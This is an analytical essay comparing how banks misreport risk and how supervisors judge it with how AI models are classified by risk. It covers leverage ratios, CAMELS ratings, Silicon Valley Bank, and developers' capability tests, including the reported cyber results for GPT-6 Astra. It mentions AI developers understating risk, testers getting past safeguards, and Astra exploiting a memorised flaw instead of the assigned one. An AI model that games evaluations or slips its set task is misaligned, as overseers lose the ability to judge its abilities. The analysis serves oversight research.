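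Trading risk should be easier to check than loan risk. A bank reports its value-at-risk, typically the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If it reports honestly, its losses should exceed that figure on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng explain in slides on *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that required capital is a multiple of the reported figure. The multiple depends on how often the bank's losses exceeded that figure in the past year, so a bank that understates its risk can expect a penalty.

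Banks still understated their risk. Begley and colleagues (2017) find that when a bank's equity capital falls, its losses exceed the risk level it reported substantially more often in the next quarter. In a first draft from 2014, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was followed by three times as many of these breaches. The understatement was greatest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures. A bank that has just lost money may also be facing unusually volatile markets, which could cause some breaches without any underreporting. To address this, Begley and colleagues examine a threshold in the Basel rules where the benefit of underreporting changes suddenly, and they still find evidence that the incentive matters.

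Errors in loan estimates take far longer to show. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and reports a default probability of 0.3 percent when the true figure is 0.4 percent. It expects three defaults a year and gets four on average. If defaults were independent, it would take about 12 years for the total difference to reach twice the usual random variation. Companies tend to default together in recessions, so it would take even longer in practice.

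### When simple measures work better

After the 2008 crisis, some regulators began to doubt whether more precise risk weights were worth having. Haldane and Madouros (2012), both then at the Bank of England, argued in *The Dog And The Frisbee* that the complex regulation of recent decades may be a poor way to control crises. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee by watching it and adjusting its run, without solving equations of motion.

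The leverage ratio is a simple measure that divides a bank's capital by its total assets, without risk weights. Among large banks just before the crisis, it was better than the risk-weighted ratio at separating those that later failed from those that survived.

Aikman and colleagues (2014), in the Bank of England paper *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, also found that simple indicators often predicted failures in the crisis better than complex ones. Simple methods did better mainly when there was little data, or when extreme losses were more common than a bell curve would predict.

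A method that ignores some information can be more accurate than one that uses it. Suppose there are two kinds of company, with true default rates of 1 and 1.5 percent. A detailed method estimates a separate rate for each kind. A crude method uses one rate for both, so it is wrong for each kind by a quarter of a percentage point even with perfect data. The table gives the typical error of each method, in percentage points, if defaults are independent.

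| Loans observed of each kind | Detailed method, safer kind | Detailed method, riskier kind | Crude method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 4,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

With 200 loans of each kind, chance affects the results so much that the detailed method is less accurate for both. With 4,000 of each, it is clearly the more accurate method. The same reasoning suggests that risk weights should work well for credit cards and home loans, where banks see thousands of defaults, and badly for loans to governments and giant companies.

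A simple measure is also preferable because it is harder to game. A bank that chooses thousands of parameters can reach a convenient answer in many more ways than one that must report its total assets. Behn and colleagues find that the link between capital and actual losses was weakest in the advanced version of the internal approach, which gives banks the most discretion.

### The case against ignoring risk

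A rule that uses only the leverage ratio has a worse version of Basel I's problem. If a bank needs $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, it needs the same amount whether those assets are government bonds or loans to financially weak companies. A bank that is short of capital then has a reason to sell its safest assets first, because they earn the least per dollar of required capital.

American regulators accepted a version of this argument in November 2025, when they loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reports that the regulators wanted to stop the requirement from discouraging low-risk business, such as dealing in US government bonds. They estimated that the change would reduce the parent companies' core capital requirement by less than 2 percent. Critics wanted to keep the higher leverage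 requirement, particularly after the bank failures of 2023.

The leverage ratio predicted failures well, but before the crisis few countries outside North America required banks to meet one, so most of the large banks had little reason to adjust their business to improve it. Once the ratio becomes a binding rule, banks can swap safe assets for risky ones without changing it, and a low ratio may then be a less reliable sign of failure for supervisors.

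### The leverage ratio and the output floor

The Basel Committee's answer was to keep the risk weights but limit how much a bank can gain from them. Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, added a leverage ratio of 3 percent as a backstop. Revisions in 2017 added an output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard weights:

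risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the figure from the bank's models) and (72.5% × the figure from standard weights)

Suppose a bank has $150 billion of assets. Its risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the standard weights but only $60 billion according to its own models. Leaving aside the differences in which kinds of capital count, the requirements are:

| Rule | Calculation | Capital |
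|---|---|---|
| The bank's own models | 8% × $60 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Output floor | 8% × 72.5% × $100 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × $150 billion | $4.5 billion |

The bank has to meet all three, so it needs $5.8 billion. Under the standard weights alone it would need $8 billion, so its models still save it $2.2 billion. But lowering the models' figure from $60 billion to $50 billion would save it nothing more, because the floor wouldn't change.

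The floor limits how much a bank can gain by underreporting risk, but it doesn't detect underreporting, and it treats honest and dishonest banks alike. If the bank really had unusually safe borrowers, and $60 billion was the right figure, it would hold capital for risks it hadn't taken. Above the floor, banks have as much incentive to report low estimates as before.

The backstop can also cause problems by requiring more capital for very safe assets. If the same bank bought another $60 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero, its risk-weighted requirements wouldn't change, but the leverage ratio would now require 3% × $210 billion, or $6.3 billion. The bank would need half a billion dollars more capital than before.

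The 2017 revisions also barred banks from using their own estimates of loss given default (LGD) for loans to large companies or other banks, where there are few defaults to learn from. Banks still use models where there is more data.

### The American revision of 2026

The United States has still not adopted the 2017 standards. Regulators first tried in July 2023 and again on 19 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. Existing American rules are stricter about models than the output floor. The largest banks calculate their requirements with both standard weights and their own models, and the higher result applies, as Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains. A model can therefore raise a bank's requirement but can't lower it below the standard figure.

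The new proposal would abolish the calculation based on banks' own models and leave the largest banks with one standardised method. A bank with a large trading business could still ask its supervisor for permission to use models for market risk, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026).

A more automatic method isn't necessarily stricter. Jones Day reports that the proposals, which include a revised surcharge for the most important banks, should help reduce the largest banks' core capital requirements by about 4.8 percent, or $42.1 billion. That figure also includes the effects of the looser leverage requirement and planned changes to the stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical crisis. The 2023 version, which banks lobbied hard against, would have raised capital requirements by as much as 20 percent,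 according to *Lazít a Fed* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

Banks have also asked for changes to the new version, including its treatment of credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. Banks currently hold no capital for these lines, but the proposal would make them count 10 percent of the unused amount when calculating their capital requirements. Banks say they might then have to offer less credit, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis. Every bank will apply the chosen percentage mechanically, but regulators have to judge how banks behave under pressure in order to choose it.

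On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued the Fed and Bowman, accusing her of meeting secretly with the heads of large Wall Street banks to manipulate the rules. The Fed has asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules aren't final (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). The accusation is unproven, but it concerns the period before a fixed rule is final, when the rule is most open to pressure.

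### From banks to AI developers

The German result is probably the most useful one for AI. Banks' estimates were reasonably accurate until they began to cost the banks money. An AI developer that now publishes candid estimates of what its models can do might likewise become less candid, without anyone deciding to lie, once a law attaches expensive duties to those estimates. A supervisor shouldn't assume that estimates made under voluntary policies will stay as good when they determine a legal risk class.

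A supervisor could also copy the studies' methods. It could give the same model to several developers or outside evaluators and ask each for a risk estimate, as the Basel Committee did with borrowers. It could also check whether developers near a threshold report lower risk than others for comparable models. If the results resembled those in banking, the evaluators would agree fairly well about which models were most dangerous but not about how dangerous they were. Such estimates would help a supervisor decide which models to examine first, but would be much less reliable for deciding whether a model was above a fixed threshold.

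The repairs are harder to apply to AI developers. A leverage ratio works because auditors can check both a bank's capital and its total assets, and because both are in dollars. An AI developer's accounts record what it spent on chips and salaries, but not how much harm its models could do. Training compute is the nearest equivalent to total assets, and outsiders can partly check it, but it measures an input to the model rather than its risk.

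A bank's $8 of capital also absorbs $8 of losses whether they come from a recession, a fraud or something no model included, so the rule can be useful even when the risk estimate is wrong. Safety work can't do this, because money spent on testing a model for hacking skill does nothing about a danger the tests didn't cover. Some writers have proposed buffers similar to bank capital for AI developers.

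The biggest difference between banking and AI is that AI has too few failures to check risk estimates against. Suppose 50 advanced models are in use, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999^500, or 61 percent. If the true risk were ten times lower, the chance would be 95 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be unsurprising either way, and would probably not expose a developer that understated its risk tenfold.

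Haldane and Madouros's reasoning implies that having so little data should favour simple measures. The lack of data is a reason to avoid an elaborate formula with a weight for every cause of risk. But the leverage ratio is well regarded because it identified banks that later failed, and no simple measure in AI has passed a similar test, so training compute may be no better than a complicated formula.

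Supervisors could record smaller, more frequent failures, such as testers getting past a model's safeguards or an agent going beyond what its user authorised. With hundreds of cases a year, they could check a developer's predictions about those failures much as they check a bank's value-at-risk. They would still have to judge how much they can infer about the risk of a catastrophe from a good record on small failures.

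## How reliable expert judgement is

Banks that estimated their own risks had a financial incentive to estimate low, and their estimates were low. An official who classifies a developer's AI model has no such incentive, but can still get it wrong. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

### Experts against formulas

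The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the comparison between expert judgement and formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An expert and a formula receive the same facts about a person, such as test results and a life history, and each predicts an outcome, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. The expert thinks the case over and may discuss it with colleagues, while the formula combines the facts in the same way every time. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 of these comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and found that the formula predicted at least as well as the expert in almost all of them.

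In 2000, Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies comparing formulas with expert judgement. On average, the formulas were more accurate by a modest margin of about 10 percent. In many studies the two methods roughly tied. Experts did better in no more than 5 percent of the studies, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

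Even a formula with untuned weights can predict better than experts. In a 1979 paper on simple linear models, the psychologist Robyn Dawes described an admissions committee at the University of Oregon. Its ratings of applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers gave the same students a few years later. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the quality of the student's college reached 0.48. To build it, Dawes only had to know which facts mattered and that higher values of each were better.

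Formulas usually outperform experts because they are consistent. An expert assessing students may give the most weight to grades on Monday and to test scores on Friday, and that variation adds error without adding information. Researchers have built formulas that imitate a particular expert's habits, and these often predict better than the expert.

Meehl allowed one important exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does almost every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Model B, which is skilled at hacking but was trained with little compute, is a similar case. However, experts see such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that when clinicians were free to overrule a formula, they made more correct predictions wrong than wrong predictions correct. This is a reason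 to let experts adjust a score only within limits.

A panel of experts could still do better than a compute threshold. In these studies the expert and the formula had the same facts, whereas a panel can run new tests on a model and a compute threshold uses only compute. The researchers could also check their formulas against what later happened to the patients and students. Dawes's equal weights partly answer the objection that nobody knows how much each cause of AI risk should count, but there are no catastrophes to test the resulting score against.

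### Bias and noise

Bias is a judge's average error. Noise is how much the errors vary around that average. For example, two panels may disagree about the same model, or one panel would have scored it differently a week later.

In this invented example, two panels score the same ten models from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more puts a model in the high-risk class.

| Model | True risk | Lenient panel | Erratic panel |
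|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| 6 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| 7 | 55 | 45 | 65 |
| 8 | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| 9 | 75 | 65 | 85 |
| 10 | 85 | 75 | 75 |

Both panels are wrong by 10 points on every model. The lenient panel has a bias of −10 and no noise, and it misses Models 6 and 7. The erratic panel has noise of 10 but no bias, because its errors cancel out. It misses Model 6 and raises a false alarm about Model 4. The average squared error equals bias² + noise², which is 100 for both.

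Averaging the scores of four equally erratic panels would halve the noise if their errors were independent, but it would not remove any leniency the panels shared. Adding 10 points to every score would fully correct the lenient panel's bias, but somebody would first have to discover that bias, which normally requires knowing the true risks. Noise is easier to detect, because a supervisor can give two panels the same file and compare their scores, even if nobody ever learns the right answer.

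### The ratings that bank examiners give

American supervisors have rated banks by judgement for decades, alongside numerical capital rules. Examiners read a bank's documents, review its loans and meet its managers. They then assign a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can find cash when it needs it) and sensitivity to market risk.

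Examiners score each of the six components, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They set the overall score by judging how much each weakness matters, not by averaging the component scores. The overall score works much like a risk class. A bank rated 1 or 2 raises few concerns, while a worse rating can increase its deposit insurance premiums and make it harder to get a merger approved.

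*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence on how consistently examiners apply this scale. Ideally, two examiners would rate the same bank on the same day. A 1994 US law meant to cut paperwork created something close to this. Most healthy state-chartered banks had faced both state and federal examiners in the same year, but now the two alternated every 12 or 18 months. Because they alternated on a fixed schedule, there was no reason for federal examinations to coincide with the times when a bank was in worse shape.

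Yet ratings tended to fall when federal examiners came and recover when state examiners did. In their 2013 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues give these shares for 1996 to 2010:

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal and state examiners rated the same banks on the same scale, but they differed on all six components of the rating, most of all on management, where examiners have the most discretion. Most examinations did not change a bank's rating. After a first federal examination, however, the share of banks downgraded exceeded the share upgraded by about 7 percentage points, and at the next state examination upgrades exceeded downgrades by about 5 points.

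This is a difference in bias, since one group was consistently more lenient. The rotation can't show which group was right, but other evidence suggests it was the federal examiners. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a bank was more likely to fail later if its state rating was generous compared with its federal one. That evidence is harder to interpret than the rotation, because a weak local economy could both cause banks to fail and make state examiners more lenient.

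Banks also responded to the tougher federal examiners. When it was those examiners' turn, banks reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits, and some of these changes began shortly before the examiners arrived. The effect of judgement on safety therefore depends on who is judging, even when all examiners have the same manual.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors, and grew to more than $200 billion in assets. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover, and it put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed the next morning.

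The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. Vice Chair Michael Barr wrote in the cover letter that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". Staff who had not supervised the bank conducted the review, but the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they had only about six weeks and already knew the bank had failed. Their chronology comes mostly from the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

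| Date | What supervisors saw or did |
|---|---|
| March 2019, April 2020 | They criticise the bank's risk management but rate management 2, "satisfactory" |
| May 2021 | They rate management 2 again |
| November 2021 | A new, larger team reports six weaknesses in how the bank manages liquidity |
| May 2022 | The team finds the board, risk management and internal audit ineffective |
| 17 August 2022 | Management and the overall rating fall to 3; liquidity falls only from 1 to 2 |
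| 31 August 2022 | The bank's own stress test shows it about $18 billion short of cash over 30 days |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails with 31 supervisory findings still open |

Examiners had therefore noticed much of what was wrong, but they took nine and a half months to downgrade the bank after the liquidity findings. It failed less than seven months later. The San Francisco Fed also announced an informal enforcement action in August 2022, but the Federal Reserve had not finalised it when the bank failed, according to the Government Accountability Office report that American Banker describes.

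The reviewers give several reasons for the delay. The new supervisory team was reluctant to overturn a "satisfactory" rating that colleagues had issued only months before, so it asked for more examination work first. Supervisors also let the bank's strong profits offset its weak management, although the weaknesses just hadn't cost the bank money yet. They gave the bank credit for progress when it was still far below the required standard. They could have cited a violation when its chief risk officer left in April 2022, but they waited because the bank was looking for a replacement.

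The examiners missed some things altogether. When the bank was smaller, one examiner typically covered liquidity, interest rates and the investment portfolio. Liquidity had the best possible rating, which was a reason to examine it lightly, so a mistake in the rating was less likely to be corrected. Of the 31 findings open at the end, six concerned liquidity and one the modelling of interest-rate risk. Many of the others were about information technology.

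The case shows that competent people can know most of the relevant facts and still leave a bank in the wrong class. One failure can't show how often examiners are wrong, because other banks may have had equally bad findings and survived without anyone writing a long report about them.

### Were the thresholds to blame?

A rival explanation is that a numerical threshold was at fault. The Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely above a certain size, and in July 2018, after Congress relaxed the law, its Board raised that threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve reviewers estimate that this delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Staff described a "cliff effect" when the bank crossed the threshold in 2021, because its new supervisory team had to be built after it moved to closer supervision. Supervisors had also held back as the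 bank approached $100 billion, because senior officials didn't want them to apply the stricter requirements early.

Karen Petrou, a banking analyst, complains that regulators categorised banks almost entirely by size, even though the rules let them move a bank into a stricter category over other concerns (*Why Scoring is Better Than Tailoring*, 2025). The EU could similarly fail to use its power to designate AI models below the compute threshold.

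Others reject the emphasis on thresholds. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that the Fed should have blamed inflation and its own interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 reforms. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness blamed highly subjective ratings and a preoccupation with process. He pointed out that supervisors knew the bank was breaking the stricter liquidity standards but didn't enforce them.

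The dates support part of each account. The larger team found serious problems within months of taking over, so a lower threshold would probably have exposed them years earlier, when the bank was smaller and had more time to fix them. But the threshold can't explain why the experts still hesitated after November 2021, when the bank was already in the strict class and they had their evidence.

### Narrowing the examiners' discretion

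American agencies have since tried to make supervision more predictable. On 27 August 2026, two bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, finalised a rule on when examiners may issue a formal demand for corrective action, known as a "matter requiring attention". Unless a bank has broken the law, examiners now have to show that a practice falls short of prudent standards and could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. The agencies declined to set a numerical threshold for "material", according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision on Material*, so examiners still have to use a good deal of judgement.

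In May 2026 the FFIEC, which coordinates federal bank regulators, proposed the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years. Examiners would no longer give management special weight in the overall rating, and they would generally need to find material financial risk before giving a 3 or worse for weak risk management (Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System*, 2026). Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, supported the direction of the changes but thought the draft did too little about "double counting", in which a bank loses marks for poor earnings and then again for the management that produced them (ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system*, 2026).

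The FFIEC (2026) announced the final version of its revisions to the CAMELS rating system on 4 December and recommended that the agencies adopt it. OCC examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC completes its own process, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

It is hard to say whether these changes would have helped with Silicon Valley Bank. They might have shifted examiners' attention from information technology to deposits and interest rates. But supervisors downgraded the bank in August 2022 for poor governance, while its finances still looked satisfactory to them, and under the proposed test they might have waited even longer. Weak safety management at an AI developer can also be visible long before it does any harm, so a supervisor would face the same choice between acting early and waiting.

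### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts have excellent intuition. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes, and the expert needs plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players have both, but people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events have neither. These people may feel just as sure of themselves, and Kahneman and Klein warn against treating confidence as evidence of skill.

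Bank examiners are somewhere in between. They see many banks, but failures are rare and can come years after the warning signs. Feedback can also be misleading. Several profitable years at Silicon Valley Bank made its weak risk management seem harmless.

Catastrophic AI risk meets neither condition. Each generation of models has new abilities, so a sign that was harmless last year may not be harmless now. Experts also get almost no feedback. Even ten years without a catastrophe would reveal little about the true risk, so an official could spend a whole career classifying models without learning whether their judgement was good.

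Expert judgement is much more promising on narrower questions. Someone who tries to get past a model's safeguards knows within minutes whether the attempt worked, and can practise on hundreds of variations. A security specialist can check whether a flaw identified by a model is real. These are good reasons to trust experienced testers on what a model can do today, but there is much less reason to trust anyone's sense of how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster. A supervisor could ask for the two judgements separately, so that confidence in the first doesn't raise confidence in the second.

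### Capture and political pressure

Besides making honest mistakes, a supervisor can assign the wrong risk class because someone wants that result, or because the supervisor has come to share the regulated company's interests, which economists call capture.

Agarwal and colleagues found that concern for the local economy helped explain the leniency of state examiners, with local unemployment the strongest factor. Some state agencies were also short of money and skilled staff. The study found no support for the common "revolving door" explanation, that officials go easy on companies that may later hire them. Examiners can therefore be lenient without being corrupt, and an AI supervisor in a place that depends on a few large developers for jobs and tax revenue might face similar pressure to be lenient.

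Companies can also choose their supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal regulator in 2007, after its existing ones had examined its property appraisals and some of its loans more closely. An agency that can lose companies to a rival has a reason to be lenient, even if each of its examiners is scrupulous.

There is little evidence that Silicon Valley Bank captured its supervisor, the San Francisco Fed. The bank's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Fed's board. According to the ABA Banking Journal, officials considered removing him from the board while they were discussing a downgrade of the bank's rating, but decided that this could reveal confidential information and alarm the market. His board seat was awkward, but it doesn't show that he influenced the rating.

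The evidence for political pressure is somewhat better. Staff repeatedly told the Federal Reserve reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required this, and the reviewers concede that the effect of this pressure on Silicon Valley Bank is hard to judge. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the blog bankregblog, calls these conclusions the most interesting in the review and the most nebulous.

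Capture usually makes supervisors too lenient, whereas political pressure can make them too lenient or too strict, and may reverse after an election. Adding examiners to a panel does little to correct either bias, because everyone on the panel is under the same pressure. Other protections are needed, such as secure budgets, limits on staff moving between the agency and industry, and a second agency that rates some of the same models.

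### What improves judgement

The cheapest remedy is to have experts write down their ratings before they talk. Suppose five experts each have noise of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the noise in their average is 10/√5, or about 4.5. If they talk first and drift towards the most senior or confident person, their errors become correlated. With *n* experts and a correlation of *r*, the noise in the average is

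10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of five experts' ratings has an error of about 8.2, so the panel is hardly better than one person. Independent ratings don't help much if every expert reads the same misleading file from the developer. Discussion after the ratings is still worthwhile, because one expert may know a decisive fact that the others lack.

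A structured scale makes experts judge the parts of a case separately before they give an overall score. State and federal examiners who used one such scale, CAMELS, still disagreed on every component. They disagreed most on management, the vaguest component, which suggests that concrete definitions help. For example, "weak security" leaves far more room for disagreement than "an employee could copy the model's weights without a second person's approval".

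Written reasons let outsiders find out later what went wrong, as the Fed's reviewers did with Silicon Valley Bank. But they can also delay decisions. The bank's supervisors wanted more evidence before they would lower a rating, but could keep it at "satisfactory" without meeting the same standard. An AI supervisor could avoid this imbalance by requiring the same quality of evidence to leave a model in the low class as to move it up.

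Tracked forecasts are the best evidence of which experts to listen to. For example, an expert might give an 80 percent chance that outside testers will get past a model's safeguards within a month. The supervisor scores the forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the testers succeed and 0 if they fail. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they succeed and 0.64 if they fail. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, so an expert whose average over many forecasts is no lower than that is adding nothing.

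An expert's good record on questions with known answers is only weak evidence that their forecasts of catastrophe are reliable, and the same is true of developers who predict small failures well. But a poor record is a good reason to give an expert less say on questions whose answers are unknown.

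## Expert judgement in AI classification today

AI companies now rely mostly on judgement to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Their early policies used more arithmetic, at least to decide when to run tests. For this, companies tracked effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer uses twice as many operations as before, and a new method gets three times as much out of each one, effective compute rises sixfold.

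Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, three months later, called for them after every twofold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Anyone with the compute figures could tell when a test was due, but people still had to decide what the results meant, and that became harder as the models improved.

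### When models pass every test

An easy test is useful for ruling out danger. A model that can't spot a mistake in a laboratory protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon. But if a model passes, it may be dangerous, or the test may have been too easy.

Many company tests are now too easy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's pre-release tests, the company had retired the two automated tests it used to identify a "High" level of cyber ability because its models had saturated them. Claude Mythos Preview also saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that model's system card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk was still low, but had to make judgement calls because of this saturation. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold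 and more on an overall assessment of risk.

One substitute is to ask people. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked some of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Staff who use a model all day know it better than outsiders do, but they work for the company that wants to release it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had put the model in the right class but that its process for deciding was breaking down.

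OpenAI also surveys outsiders, mainly to decide which test scores should cause concern. Its biology tests for Astra show how much these "indicative thresholds" depend on judgement. A model reaches the High level if it could help a novice create a known biological threat, and the Critical level if it could help an expert create a new one or carry out the whole process without human help.

| What the test measures | Level | Indicative threshold | Main source of the threshold | Astra's score |
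|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | Scores of human experts | 56%, or 63% adjusted |
| Errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | Scores of human experts | 41%, or 45% adjusted |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | High | 80% | Scores of human experts | 63%, or 90% adjusted |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36% | Scores of human experts | 48%, or 63% adjusted |
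| Predicting whether a viral shell will form | Critical | 0.60 | Expert guidance | 0.53 |
| Predicting how a protein will work | Critical | 0.60 | Survey of 14 outside experts | 0.40 |
| Predicting which cells a virus can enter | Critical | 0.75 | Survey of 14 outside experts | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria will mutate | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | Survey of 14 outside experts | 12.58 |

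The adjusted scores count a refusal as a correct answer, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly. Astra exceeded two of the four High thresholds on the raw scores and three on the adjusted scores. OpenAI had no formula for how many tests a model had to pass to be treated as High. It used the adjusted scores and treated Astra as High, although it suspected that two of the three tests Astra passed had become too easy.

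Astra's scores fell below all four thresholds for the Critical level in biology, so OpenAI didn't put it in that class. Most were low enough that a modest change in the threshold would make no difference. The viral-shell score was closer and would have passed a threshold of 0.52. OpenAI concedes that the three thresholds informed by the survey were difficult to set, and it expects to change its methods and thresholds.

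### Classifying a model because nobody can rule out the danger

Companies also use precautionary classification, in which a model goes into the high class unless its developer can show that it belongs in the low one. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 is an early example. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons for which its policy required ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

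The earlier comparison of misses and false alarms gives a rough test of when this makes sense. Suppose experts think there is a probability *p* that a model is dangerous, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs *M*. Putting the model in the low class has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and putting it in the high class has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The high class is cheaper when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *M*)

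If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the high class is the better choice once the probability *p* that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5 percent. Precaution is therefore reasonable even when a model is probably harmless. But a developer that says only that it "cannot rule out" a danger could mean a probability of 5 percent or 50, and another developer with the same evidence might rule the danger out.

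### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a precautionary judgement about Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026 and a firmer one in September. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. (A hardened system has extra defences against attackers.)

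OpenAI made the first announcement on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded from expert assessments and the previous few days' test results that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

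OpenAI then collected more evidence. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model and published the system card.

| Evidence | Result | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 100% | The test is public, but repeating the result takes access to Astra with fewer restrictions |
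| OpenAI's own version, with 20 more recent flaws | Far more successful attacks than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Very little, because the test is internal |
| Attacks on a browser and an operating system, supervised by OpenAI's experts | Both succeeded | OpenAI withheld the product names and methods, but reported the flaws to the products' maintainers |
| Tests by Irregular, an outside security firm | 86 of 226 challenges solved on one suite, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI published Irregular's main results, but not the flaws it found |

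Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the flaws were probably in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built the newer set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

The supervised attacks were closer to what the threshold describes. The experts could monitor safety and confirm the results, but they couldn't give Astra any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

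Irregular's results fit the finding less well. The firm saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because the set-ups did, since OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day. Tests can also show only the minimum a model can do. Still, the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described two successes. Someone had to judge that these, together with the benchmarks, were enough to infer many. That inference is sensible for a company worried about missing a dangerous capability, but a stricter reader could have concluded only that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra meets the condition.

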